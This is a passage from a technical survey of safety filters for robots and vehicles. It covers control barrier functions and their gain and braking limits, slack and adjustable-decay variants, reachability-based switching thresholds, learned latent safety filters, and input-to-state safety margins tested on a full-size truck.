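The other two mismatches matter more for safety. At 1 metre per second, a gain of 4 needs at most 4 metres per second squared and a gain of 5 needs exactly the 5 available, but the robot collided in 17% and 50% of the trials, respectively. The straight-line braking limit cannot explain these collisions. In two dimensions, the filter may have to avoid several obstacles with the same limited acceleration, and an action that avoids one may not avoid another. The filter also holds each command for 10 milliseconds, while the theorem assumes continuous control. Kim gives both reasons for collisions in a different experiment, described below, but does not explain these two results.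 Keeping the gain below b_max/v_max is necessary for a guarantee in one dimension, but it isn't enough to make a robot safe among several obstacles.

Kim compared the barrier with a simpler check that only required the robot to be clear of obstacles two time steps later. With this check, the robot collided in 87% to 93% of the trials, depending on top speed. Two steps last 20 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres in that time but needs 10 centimetres to stop, so the check responds much too late. At 5 metres per second, the robot travels 10 centimetres and needs 2.5 metres to stop.

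Kim also reports how often the filter's optimisation had no solution. With the barrier, this happened in none of the trials at gains of 1 and 2 and in at most 8% at higher gains. With the two-step check, the reported rate was 0%, even though just before most impacts no permitted braking could have kept the robot clear for two more steps. Either Kim counted these trials only as collisions, or the simulation did not enforce the check strictly, so the rates can't be used to work out how many collisions the braking limit caused.

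### Robots that can stop instantly

Kim ran the same comparison on two systems without inertia. One was a robot that instantly reached any commanded speed up to 5 metres per second, and the other was a three-link arm whose joints did the same up to 2 radians per second. Neither system collided in any trial at any gain from 1 to 5, and the optimisation always had a solution. A simple check of the distance at the next step did equally well.

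A zero command stops a system without inertia where it is, so a safe action always exists. Kim calls such systems passively safe. If every gain and even the crudest check succeed in a test, the test can't show which gain is safe for a robot with mass, or whether the barrier contributes anything. This is a problem when a paper states its theorem for machines in general but presents a test on a model without inertia as evidence for it.

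The safety filter can reasonably treat speed as the action on many robot arms, because a fast inner controller makes the joints follow speed commands closely. But the demonstration covers only machines for which this works, and only while the joints keep following the commands closely.

Instant stopping also protects a robot only from stationary obstacles, because an obstacle moving towards the robot shrinks the margin even if the robot does nothing. Kim tested a robot without inertia among 10 to 20 moving obstacles, steered by a policy learned by trial and error. With 20 obstacles, the robot collided in 19.4% of 500 runs without a filter and in 10.8% with one. Training the policy with an extra reward for obeying the barrier rule reduced these rates to 15.6% without the filter and 9.8% with it. The filter prevented more collisions than the reward did, but neither came close to forward invariance.

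### When no action satisfies the constraint

A filter that finds no permitted action still has to send a command. One way to make the optimisation solvable again is a slack variable, δ, which lets it break a constraint at a price:

ḣ ≥ −αh − δ, with δ ≥ 0

The filter then minimises the correction plus a penalty on δ. At the boundary, where h is zero, the constraint becomes ḣ ≥ −δ. Any positive δ lets the margin turn negative, so the rule no longer guarantees forward invariance.

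The penalty is also a safety setting. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, with a gain of 4 and brakes that can deliver 5 metres per second squared. The rule requires braking of 8, and the nominal controller commands none. If the filter minimises b² + Mδ², where b is the braking and δ is the shortfall from the rule, then with M = 1 it chooses b = 4 and δ = 4. It leaves some braking unused even though the rule requires more than the brakes can deliver. With M = 10, it brakes as hard as it can.

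Garg and colleagues describe a common optimization program that has one constraint for progress towards the goal and another for safety, with slack only on the progress constraint. This resolves conflicts between the task and safety, but it does not help when the safety constraint demands more braking than the machine has.

The optimal-decay barrier of Zeng and colleagues instead lets the filter adjust the decay rate as it runs:

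ḣ ≥ −ωαh

The filter chooses the factor ω together with the action, with a penalty p(ω − ω₀)² for moving ω away from a preferred value ω₀. While h is positive, a large enough ω makes the constraint satisfiable. When h is zero, ω has no effect, and the constraint is again that the margin must not fall. Unlike a slack variable, ω can't permit a violation at the boundary, so if the machine arrives there too fast, no action satisfies the constraint.

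Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated car approaching a slower one 100 metres ahead. The slower car drove at 16 metres per second, and the approaching car could brake at up to a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 metres per second squared. The margin was the gap minus the distance the approaching car covers in 1.8 seconds. At initial speeds of 26 and 28 metres per second, the ordinary and adjustable filters behaved identically. At 30 and 32, the ordinary filter was left with no permitted action, while the adjustable one raised ω and kept the car safe.

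In those runs, the penalty weight p was 100 million. With p = 100 and an initial speed of 32, the car became unsafe after about 4 seconds. The filter can change ω to keep the optimisation solvable, but the penalty for doing so was now so small that the filter let the margin shrink faster instead of braking harder early on. This used up the distance the car needed for braking. When the margin reached zero, the car must have been going faster than about 20.6 metres per second, the limit below which it can hold its margin at that point, including the effect of drag.

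For a second-order barrier, the adjustable factor ω usually multiplies the second gain, so the wall robot's constraint becomes b ≥ α₁v − ωα₂h₂. At the robot's speed limit, h₂ is zero and the required braking is still α₁v, whatever the value of ω. An adjustable second gain therefore does not remove the αv limit.

*On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method does guarantee forward invariance under certain conditions, one of which is that the actuators have no limit. The method can help even when actuators are unlimited. In the paper's example, a robot with mass moves along a line and must stay within 1 metre of the centre, with the margin h = 1 − x². At the centre, acceleration has no immediate effect on the second-order margin, and the ordinary filter's commands grow without bound nearby. The adjustable factor kept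 the commands finite. The paper leaves to future work the case of limited actuators, for which Zeng and colleagues designed the method.

The designer still has to choose the preferred value and the penalty weight. In *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, Dzhumageldyev (2025) tunes them by trial and error in simulation, for a controller that also plans several steps ahead.

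If no action satisfies even the adjusted constraint, the filter needs a fixed fallback response. In the corridor simulation, Lin and colleagues applied maximum braking whenever the optimisation had no solution. For a robot approaching a wall in a straight line, full braking is the best response, but it prevents a collision only if the remaining distance is at least v²/(2b_max).

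## Thresholds for switching to a backup controller

The repaired margin of Lin and colleagues is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. It equals the gap that will remain if the robot starts braking as hard as it can now. A robot that is 1 metre from the wall, moving at 5 metres per second and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 2.5 metres to stop. Its margin is therefore −1.5 metres, and it will crash whatever it does.

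The safety value function, V, extends this idea to other machines. It is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from state x, under the best possible control:

V(x) = max over control strategies of [min over future times t of h(x(t))]

Here h is the plain margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. V is positive if some sequence of actions keeps the system clear of failure, and negative if failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. When wind or modelling errors can push the system off course, engineers compute V for the worst such push.

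The usual way to compute V is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the failures. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives the rule for one time step, which sets a state's value to the smaller of its own margin and the value of the best state the system can reach next. Solving this on a grid is quick for small systems. Wabersich and colleagues needed about a minute on a laptop for their pendulum, which has two state variables. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) used 5.6 million grid points for a blimp with four variables. For a rocket with six, they trained a neural network to approximate V instead.

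### The least-restrictive filter

The least-restrictive filter is a switching filter that uses V as its margin, with a threshold ε:

- if V(x) > ε, apply the nominal action
- if V(x) ≤ ε, apply the backup action, which raises V as fast as possible or, failing that, keeps it from falling

With ε = 0, the filter intervenes only at the last moment when the system can still be kept safe. Any larger ε also keeps the system safe in the model, because the system can stay indefinitely within the set of states where V ≥ ε. Wabersich and colleagues use a positive ε as a buffer against numerical errors, setting it to 0.02 for the pendulum.

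A zero threshold leaves no room for delay. At 5 metres per second, the wall robot's filter would apply the brakes 2.5 metres from the wall. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, the robot covers half a metre at full speed and hits the wall at 2.2 metres per second. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the filter acts 3 metres from the wall, and the robot stops just as it reaches the wall despite the same delay.

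That calculation assumes that the robot coasts during the delay. If the nominal controller is accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, the robot reaches 5.5 metres per second, covers 0.525 metres and then needs 3.025 metres to stop. V falls by 1.05 metres instead of 0.5, so the threshold has to be twice as large. In general,

ε ≥ largest fall in V before the backup takes effect + largest overestimate of V

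For a filter that checks V at fixed intervals, the delay is one sampling period plus any actuator lag. If the estimate of V could also be 0.2 metres too high, the robot's threshold would have to be 1.25 metres.

The fall in V depends on the state. At 1 metre per second, the same delay and acceleration reduce V by only 0.25 metres, so a fixed threshold of 1.05 metres is about four times as large as necessary at that speed.

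### A threshold computed from the sampling period

Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, replaces the fixed threshold with one that adapts to the state. For each state, the method computes the lowest V that any permitted action and any disturbance could cause within one sampling period. The filter switches when this value reaches zero. Standard reachability software can do the calculation if the user sets the control to minimize V for that period.

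Borquez tested this in simulation on a robot that drives at a constant 0.3 metres per second and whose only control is steering. It had to cross a walled area with four round obstacles, and its nominal controller ignored the obstacles. The table gives the results of 100 runs per setting. Collision depth is the median distance the robot went into an obstacle or wall.

| Sampling period | Safe runs, zero threshold | Safe runs, one-step threshold | Collision depth, zero threshold | Collision depth, one-step threshold |
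| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

With a zero threshold, the robot collided in about nine runs out of ten, although the simulation assumed a perfect model and perfect knowledge of the robot's position. The one-step threshold prevented most of these collisions, but 14% to 33% of the runs still failed.

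The paper proves that the method is safe, assuming that the backup can keep V from falling once it takes over. V comes from a model in which the backup can adjust its steering continuously, but the simulated backup had to hold each command for a full period. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to this mismatch and accepts that the method gives no guarantee.

Numerical error may also have contributed, although Borquez does not discuss it. The grid points were 2 centimetres apart, and the robot moves at most 3.3 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. At that sampling period, an error of one grid cell would use up much of the extra distance. This would fit the surprising result that the one-step threshold did worst at the shortest period. Borquez's explanation is that the threshold assumes the worst possible action, which the nominal controller rarely takes, and that the spare margin this leaves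 grows with the period.

### Repeated switching

A least-restrictive filter acts forcefully as well as late, because the action that raises V fastest is usually at the actuators' limit, such as full braking or the sharpest possible turn. The filter also chatters, as the pendulum's did, and in the mathematical model it could switch infinitely often in a finite time. Wabersich and colleagues ruled out infinite switching by running the backup for a minimum time.

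A positive threshold makes the filter act sooner, but the chattering moves to the new threshold. Using separate thresholds for entry and exit slows the chattering. Suppose a massless robot drives towards the wall at 1 metre per second, its backup reverses at 0.5 metres per second, and the filter runs every 50 milliseconds. With a single threshold of 10 centimetres, the robot advances and retreats about once every 0.15 seconds. If the backup takes over at 10 centimetres and hands back control at 30, each cycle takes 0.6 seconds.

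Engineers call the gap between the entry and exit thresholds hysteresis. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a smoothed form of hysteresis to reduce chattering, but its simulations still showed some chattering as the system approached the boundary.

A gap between the two thresholds also requires a backup that can raise V. For the robot with mass, full braking only keeps V constant. If its filter returns control only at a higher V than the one at which it took over, the robot brakes to a stop and stays there until the backup reverses it.

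The smooth least-restrictive filter still waits until V reaches the threshold, but then applies the action closest to the nominal one that keeps V from falling. For a robot passing an obstacle, this can mean steering along the edge of the safe set instead of turning away as sharply as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a similar filter for robot arms. It samples 100 or 200 candidate actions, depending on the task, and applies the one closest to the nominal action among those whose value exceeds ε. If none does, the filter switches to the backup controller.

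Engineers can also apply the decay rule to V, so that the filter starts to correct the action before V reaches the threshold:

V̇ ≥ −αV

If V is exact and smooth, then for every α some permitted action satisfies the rule, as with the stopping-distance margin. The engineer can therefore change α while the system runs, without recomputing V. A very large α makes the filter behave like the smooth least-restrictive filter. When α is close to zero, the rule barely allows V to fall, and the filter behaves much like the backup controller.

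### The filters compared on a blimp and a rocket

Borquez and colleagues compared these filters on a simulated blimp that flew at 2 metres per second through a space full of spherical obstacles, in wind of up to 0.5 metres per second. The nominal controller steered toward the goal and ignored the obstacles.

Both least-restrictive filters, which used a zero threshold, let the blimp clip the obstacles slightly. They switched when V was already just below zero, because the grid and time steps had finite resolution. The plain version needed the least computing time of all the filters, but its commands used a lot of energy and changed abruptly. The smooth version reduced both problems but took longer to compute, because it solved an optimisation problem whenever it was active.

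With the decay rule, the blimp stayed clear of the obstacles. It passed fairly close to them at α = 4 per second and took a winding, inefficient route to the goal at α = 0.75. A conventional barrier filter with the same rate of 4 behaved much like the decay rule on V but had a somewhat higher task cost because its safe set was smaller.

The rocket had to reach a landing pad within one second, so its filter kept it in states from which it could still get there in time. The penalty, which combined thrust with distance from the pad, was high for small α, lowest near α = 1 and slightly higher beyond that. A filter with a large α lets the rocket follow its nominal controller for longer, but the late corrections need more thrust. Loosening a filter can therefore increase the penalty even when the filter intervenes less.

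The rocket also shows that even a very short delay can matter. In a simulation with half-millisecond steps, the rocket narrowly missed the pad when the threshold was zero. Switching at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, in units of V, corrected this. The neural network's error in estimating V may also have contributed to the miss.

In a test on a real wheeled robot, the team set the threshold of both least-restrictive filters to 0.05 in advance, and the robot avoided the obstacles. The decay rule kept it further away from them. Lowering α from 2 to 0.5 gave the largest clearance, but the robot used more energy, moved less smoothly and had a higher overall cost.

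Borquez and colleagues recommend the decay rule with a high α, partly because it needs little tuning. But a high α makes the filter intervene late, like the smooth least-restrictive filter, so an engineer who uses one still has to allow for delay and estimation error.

The smooth filter and the decay rule also need the slope of V, which does not exist everywhere. When a robot heads straight for the middle of an obstacle, hard left and hard right turns can be equally good, and V has a kink at that state. Borquez and colleagues use the slope on one side of the kink or replace V with a smooth approximation.

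### Values learned from images

For some failures, such as a robot arm spilling a bag of sweets, no formula gives the distance to failure. Engineers instead train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. People label which images show failures, a classifier learns a margin from the labels, and a second network learns V by trial and error inside the world model. The user still chooses a threshold, but it is not in metres and they cannot calculate it from a stopping distance.

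Yes-or-no labels also make the value less useful as a warning. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a classifier's margin stays almost flat in safe states, then drops suddenly at the edge of the failure region. V inherits this shape, so raising the threshold may barely make the warning earlier. They added a training penalty that limits how steeply the margin can change. In a simulated car task, this reduced the largest change in one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, without extra labels and with similar accuracy.

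With the smoother margin, a filter based on the decay rule changed the car's steering by 1.1 on average, compared with 2.0 for the switching filter, which is the 45% reduction the paper reports. But the switching filter changed the steering by only 1.5 on average with the original margin, and the reduction relative to that version is 27%.

The difference was clearer on a real robot arm, which had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Each filter ran in 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

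| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Decay rule, original margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Decay rule, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm then failed to lift the bag, so the success rate was no higher than without a filter. The decay rule did no better until Nakamura and colleagues combined it with the smooth margin. The filter could then detect small differences in safety between possible actions, and it steered the arm to a better grasp.

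### A threshold that sets the size of the failure region

In *AnySafe*, the threshold determines what counts as a failure. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table. A network scores how closely the current situation resembles that image, and any situation scoring above a chosen similarity counts as a failure. V measures how dissimilar to the image the situation will remain under the best control. Raising the threshold on V enlarges the failure region and makes the filter act sooner.

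The engineers set the threshold by conformal calibration on pairs of images labelled as similar. They can change it later without retraining the filter, because the network learned V for the similarity score rather than for a region of fixed size.

In one test, a simulated car had to stay away from a point shown in an image. A single trained filter used three thresholds, calibrated for failure regions of different radii, with a small extra margin of 0.1.

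| Intended radius | Average smallest distance from the point | Runs that stayed outside the region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 92.4% |

The distance grew by almost the same amount as the intended radius, so the threshold does control the size of the region. The average distances were 2 to 3 centimetres short of the paper's target of the radius plus 0.1. The averages also don't show that about one run in ten entered the region, even though all of them started from states where the car could have stayed safe.

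One reason may be that the calibration covers only the similarity score. The filter applies the same threshold to V, which assumes the network has learned V almost without error. If V were perfect, the two uses of the threshold would be equivalent.

The engineers replayed 15 recorded sequences of commands on a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, using two thresholds. One allowed the calibration to miss 10% of the failures and the other only 1%. The stricter threshold made the filter act sooner and kept the objects further from the forbidden region.

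A threshold can separate two situations only if the filter scores them differently. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze, where a block appeared in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings. The backup controller braked. They compared filters that encoded the image in three different ways, setting each threshold to give the same miss rate. The table shows the false-block rate, the share of safe actions that each filter refused.

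| Image encoding | Miss rate set to 0.2% | Set to 2% | Set to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model used for planning | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 28% | 16% | 4% |

The planning model's encoding had lost information about the block. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in each of 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position, even though one scene was safe and the other was not. At the 2% setting, it let through 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe, compared with 3% with the separate encoder. No threshold could have corrected this, because the two scenes in each pair had practically the same score.

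The encoding also determined how much the filter reduced the ball's success at reaching goals. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals. At the 2% setting, it still reached 72% with the separate encoder, but only 39% with the planning model's encoding, mostly because the filter kept stopping it. However, the ball hit walls in 6% of all runs with the separate encoder and 1% with the planning model's encoding, compared with 37% without a filter.

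## Extra margin for disturbances, tested on a truck

A switching filter can allow for slow brakes by taking over earlier, but a filter that uses the decay rule needs an allowance in the rule itself. Otherwise a disturbance can push the machine over the boundary. Suppose the massless robot approaches a painted line with α = 1 per second, and its motors drive it forwards up to 10 centimetres per second faster than commanded. At the line the filter commands zero speed, but the robot can still creep forwards. Past the line the filter commands it to reverse, and in the worst case the commanded reverse speed cancels the extra forward speed only 10 centimetres beyond the line.

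A disturbance can push a robot out of the safe set, but only by a limited distance if the system has a property called input-to-state safety. When the disturbance is no larger than δ, the system stays inside a larger set, where the safety margin can fall to a negative value, h*, but no lower. This larger set grows with δ and is the same as the original set when there is no disturbance. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, trace the idea to work from 2006 on controllers that never overshoot their target.

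### The added term

In the usual setting, the filter commands an action u and the machine receives u + d, where d is never larger than δ. The filter enforces a stricter version of the decay rule:

ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h that the model predicts for the commanded action. L_g h is a vector with one entry per actuator that measures how strongly the action affects that rate, and ‖L_g h‖ is its length. For the robot, ‖L_g h‖ is 1, because each extra metre per second towards the line makes the margin shrink 1 metre per second faster. The setting is ε, and a smaller ε makes the filter stricter.

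The term contains L_g h because the disturbance acts through the same actuators as the command. In states where the actuators hardly affect the margin, the disturbance hardly affects it either, so the term is small.

To find h*, write a for ‖L_g h‖. The worst disturbance lowers the actual ḣ by aδ, so

ḣ ≥ −αh + a²/ε − aδ

Completing the square gives

a²/ε − aδ = (a/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4

The actual rate is therefore at least −αh − εδ²/4. This is zero at

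h* = −εδ²/(4α)

so a system that starts in the safe set never falls below that margin. Doubling the disturbance makes h* four times as deep. The filter itself does not use δ, so the formula gives a bound for whatever disturbance occurs. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same completed square in a filter for humanoid robots.

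For the robot, ε = 20 seconds per metre lowers the speed limit by 5 centimetres per second. The formula then guarantees that the robot goes at most 5 centimetres past the line, which is exactly how far the worst disturbance would push it. With ε = 10, the worst disturbance would push the robot only to the line, but the formula guarantees only that it goes no more than 2.5 centimetres past. The drawback of this stricter setting is that the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the line when there is no disturbance.

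A larger α improves both figures. With α = 4 and ε = 10, the guaranteed overshoot falls to 0.6 centimetres because the filter drives the robot back faster once it is past the line. The undisturbed robot stops 2.5 centimetres short. Lowering α for caution therefore weakens the guarantee, even though lowering ε strengthens it.

### More robustness near the boundary

A constant ε makes the same allowance deep inside the safe set as at its edge. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let it vary with the margin:

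ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh)

At the boundary, ε equals ε₀, and λ sets how quickly ε grows with the margin. With λ = 0.4 per metre, the added term 10 metres inside the boundary is about 1/55 of its value at the boundary for the same L_g h. With λ = 0, ε is constant. The proof requires only that ε never decreases as h grows.

Outside the safe set h is negative, so ε is smaller than ε₀ and the filter pushes back harder. This improves the guarantee. The bound now appears on both sides of the equation, which engineers solve numerically:

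h* = −ε₀e^(λh*)δ²/(4α)

Two filters with the same h* can behave differently. In a 2022 pendulum example, Alan and colleagues compared ε₀ = 0.15 and λ = 0 with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12. Both pairs give h* = −0.1, and both kept the disturbed pendulum inside its original safe set. The constant setting (λ = 0) pushed the pendulum more directly upright, while the tunable one (λ = 12) let it come closer to the boundary.

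The 2021 paper also tested the idea in a detailed truck simulation. With a constant ε of 2.5, the truck left its safe set. With 1.5, it stayed inside but followed the vehicle ahead at a longer distance even at steady speed, which would probably lead other drivers to cut in. A tunable ε kept the truck inside the set without the longer gap.

### The road test

Alan and colleagues then tested the filter on a real truck, a full-size tractor unit without a trailer. The truck controlled its own speed, and a human driver steered. The nominal controller was designed to keep the truck 25 metres behind a leader travelling at 16 metres per second.

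The margin was the gap to the leader minus a required distance that depended on both vehicles' speeds. By the paper's formula, the required distance is about 21.5 metres when both travel at 16 metres per second, and 2 metres when both have stopped. At the desired gap, the truck therefore had a margin of about 3.5 metres. The filter's decay rate was 0.1 per second.

To make the runs comparable, the team recorded a lead vehicle braking hard to a stop and streamed the recording to the truck as if it were live. A real vehicle also drove ahead of the truck, but only for illustration; the team calculated the margin from the recording.

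In simulation, the nominal controller violated the required distance, while the ordinary filter, without the added term, kept it. On the road, the truck violated the required distance with both controllers in every set of repeated runs. The cause was a delay between the commanded and actual acceleration, which the simple model left out. The two differed by up to about 4 metres per second squared. When the team fed the recorded error into the simulation, both controllers failed there too, which supports this explanation.

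The team set δ to 4.5 metres per second squared, slightly above the largest measured error, and tested nine pairs of ε₀ and λ with three runs each. The table lists them by extra following distance, which is the steady gap at 16 metres per second minus the desired 25 metres.

| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed margin, h* | Lowest observed margin | Extra following distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
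| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.88 m | 2.99 m | 6.19 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.59 m | −0.86 m | 3.07 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.22 m |

Five of the nine pairs kept the required distance. The strictest constant setting, ε₀ = 0.8, left at least 22 metres of margin but doubled the following distance to about 50 metres. Loosening ε₀ to 4 cut the extra distance to 4.7 metres and still left a metre of margin. With ε₀ at 5, the truck fell 45 centimetres short of the required distance.

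The low decay rate explains much of the extra following distance at ε₀ = 0.8. When both vehicles hold the same speed, the margin h is constant, so the rule requires αh to be at least ‖L_g h‖²/ε. At 16 metres per second, ‖L_g h‖ is 1.58 seconds, which gives a margin of 31 metres, or an extra following distance of 28 metres, compared with the measured 25. With α = 1 instead of 0.1, the rule would require a margin of only 3.1 metres, which the truck already had at its desired gap. The guarantee would also improve, from −40.5 metres to −4.05. But the filter would start braking later and rely more on strong brakes, so this calculation does not show that α = 1 would have been safe on the road.

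### Guaranteed and observed margins

No run violated its guarantee, but the guarantees predicted the observed margins poorly. The pair with the best h*, ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, had the worst observed margin. With ε₀ = 4 and λ = 0, the formula allowed the margin to fall to −202.5 metres, yet the truck kept its required distance.

The extra following distance separates the outcomes much better. Every pair that added at least 4.3 metres kept the required distance, and none that added 3.5 metres or less did. The truck seems to have stayed safe mainly because it was further back when the leader braked.

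This also explains why a larger λ did worse. With ε₀ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 improved h* from −4.38 to −3.80 metres but reduced the lowest observed margin from 0.35 to −1.27 metres. Choosing λ by h* alone would therefore have led to the worse setting for this test. The larger λ strengthens the filter outside the safe set, where the formula's worst case lies, but weakens it inside the set, so the truck followed 2.5 metres closer.

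The large negative values come partly from the formula. At speeds up to 20 metres per second, ‖L_g h‖ is at most 2.3 seconds, so an error of 4.5 metres per second squared lowers ḣ by at most 10.35 metres per second. At α = 0.1, the margin therefore can't fall below −103.5 metres, even without the added term. The formula gives lower values than this for constant settings of 3, 4 and 5, because completing the square makes the bound too loose when ε is large.

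The formula also assumes that the largest error keeps pushing the truck towards the leader until the margin reaches h*. At α = 0.1, the margin takes about 10 seconds to move 63% of the way to h*. But a truck that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops from 16 metres per second in under 3 seconds, and the measured error came from a delay rather than a constant push.

The tunable version brought the guarantee much closer to the observed margins. The settings ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 4, λ = 0 had practically the same following distance, but their guarantees were −4.38 and −202.5 metres, respectively. On the road, the constant setting (λ = 0) kept slightly more margin, 1.02 metres compared with 0.35. That difference may not mean much, because each setting had only three runs and the tests covered only one braking manoeuvre.

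Even the best guarantee in the table does not rule out a collision. When both vehicles have stopped, the required distance is 2 metres, so any margin below −2 metres means contact. The 2021 paper by Alan and colleagues describes one remedy, which is to shrink the safe set so that the enlarged set fits inside the original one. This would add 4.38 metres to the required distance for ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, and 202.5 metres for ε₀ = 4 and λ = 0.

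### Guarantees that need stronger brakes

The tunable guarantee also assumes that the truck can brake as hard as the filter commands. At the guaranteed limit of −4.38 metres, ε has fallen from 0.5 to 0.087. Behind a stopped leader, the added term alone then requires at least 12.7 metres per second squared of braking. The 2021 simulations limited the truck's braking to 6. If the real truck had the same limit, the shortfall would be at least 6.7 metres per second squared, more than the 4.5 that the guarantee covers.

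Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, therefore derive a lower limit for ε:

ε(h) ≥ ‖L_g h‖²/(c + σ_max)

Here c is αh plus the rate at which the margin would change without any action, and σ_max is the most that a permitted action can add to that rate. The condition holds exactly when some permitted action satisfies the filter's rule. If c + σ_max is negative, no permitted action can satisfy even the ordinary decay rule, so no value of ε makes the filter's rule satisfiable.

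Taking logarithms turns the condition into a linear inequality in ln ε₀ and λ for each state, so a standard linear program can choose both settings using a large sample of states. In a simulation of cruise control with a braking limit of 6 metres per second squared, the paper compares this method with the trial and error used in earlier work. Settings taken from earlier work exceeded the acceleration limits. The linear program's settings stayed within the limits and gave the shortest following distance of the four versions tested.

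The program returned ε₀ = 0.0056 and λ = 0.18, but these values do not meet the paper's condition throughout the safe set. When the vehicle is standing on the boundary, 2 metres behind a stopped leader, ‖L_g h‖ is 1.1 seconds and full braking can add at most 6.6 metres per second to ḣ. There ε must be at least 1.21/6.6 ≈ 0.18, about 33 times the program's value of 0.0056. The simulated run stayed within the limits, but the settings cannot guarantee this everywhere. The condition also covers only states inside the safe set, and a disturbance can push the vehicle outside it.

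### Terms for other kinds of error

Different kinds of error call for different added terms. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) combines the many variants into a single form, which it calls parameterized barrier functions. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Robust Control Barrier Functions From a Controller Design Perspective*, set out a similar framework. The filter enforces ḣ ≥ −αh + σ, and the engineer chooses σ to suit the error:

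| What the engineer knows about the error | Added term, σ |
| --- | --- |
| It can change the machine's motion in any direction by up to m | m‖∇h‖, where ∇h is the slope of h |
| It changes the action by up to δ | δ‖L_g h‖ |
| It changes the action by up to a share p of the command | p‖L_g h‖‖u‖ |
| It changes the action by an unknown but limited amount | ‖L_g h‖²/ε |

The first three terms cancel the worst case completely, so the original safe set stays forward invariant and h* is zero. This requires a correct limit on the error and enough actuator power.

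Alan and colleagues also show that the term has to cover the whole error only at the boundary, so it can shrink inside the safe set. In the truck's simple model, for example, the second term could become δ‖L_g h‖e^(−λh). With λ = 0.4 and δ = 4.5, the truck would need a steady margin of 6.1 metres at 16 metres per second, compared with 5.5 metres for the pair ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.4. The extra 60 centimetres of following distance would improve the guarantee from −4.38 metres to zero. Both guarantees assume that the brakes can always carry out the command.

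Another way to reduce the allowance is to estimate the disturbance while the machine runs. A disturbance observer compares the predicted change in h with the actual change, and the filter cancels the estimated difference, so the added term only has to cover the remaining error. The 2025 paper tested this on a simulated swing whose length changed by an unknown amount. Over 1,000 random runs, it compared each filter's torque with that of an ideal filter that knew the full model. The worst-case filter's torque differed from the ideal by about 10 newton metres on average, even at high α. The observer brought the torque closer to the ideal, and letting the added term fade inside the set brought it closer still. But a fast observer can make a system unstable when its actuators respond late, which was the original problem with the truck.

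The third row of the table matters for brakes that deliver only part of the commanded force. Their error grows with the command, so the error in hard braking can exceed the largest error measured in a gentler test. Lyu and colleagues point out that input-to-state safety alone does not cover such errors. They propose a stronger correction whose guarantee holds even if the actuators deliver only half of what the filter commands, but it requires more control effort.

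All of these terms assume that the filter has accurate data on the machine's state. The truck's filter relied on satellite positioning and on data that the leader sent by radio, and an error in either would make it calculate the wrong margin. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) derive additional terms to account for such errors, and engineers can design these terms without knowing how large the errors are.

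## Probability levels and the risk they allow

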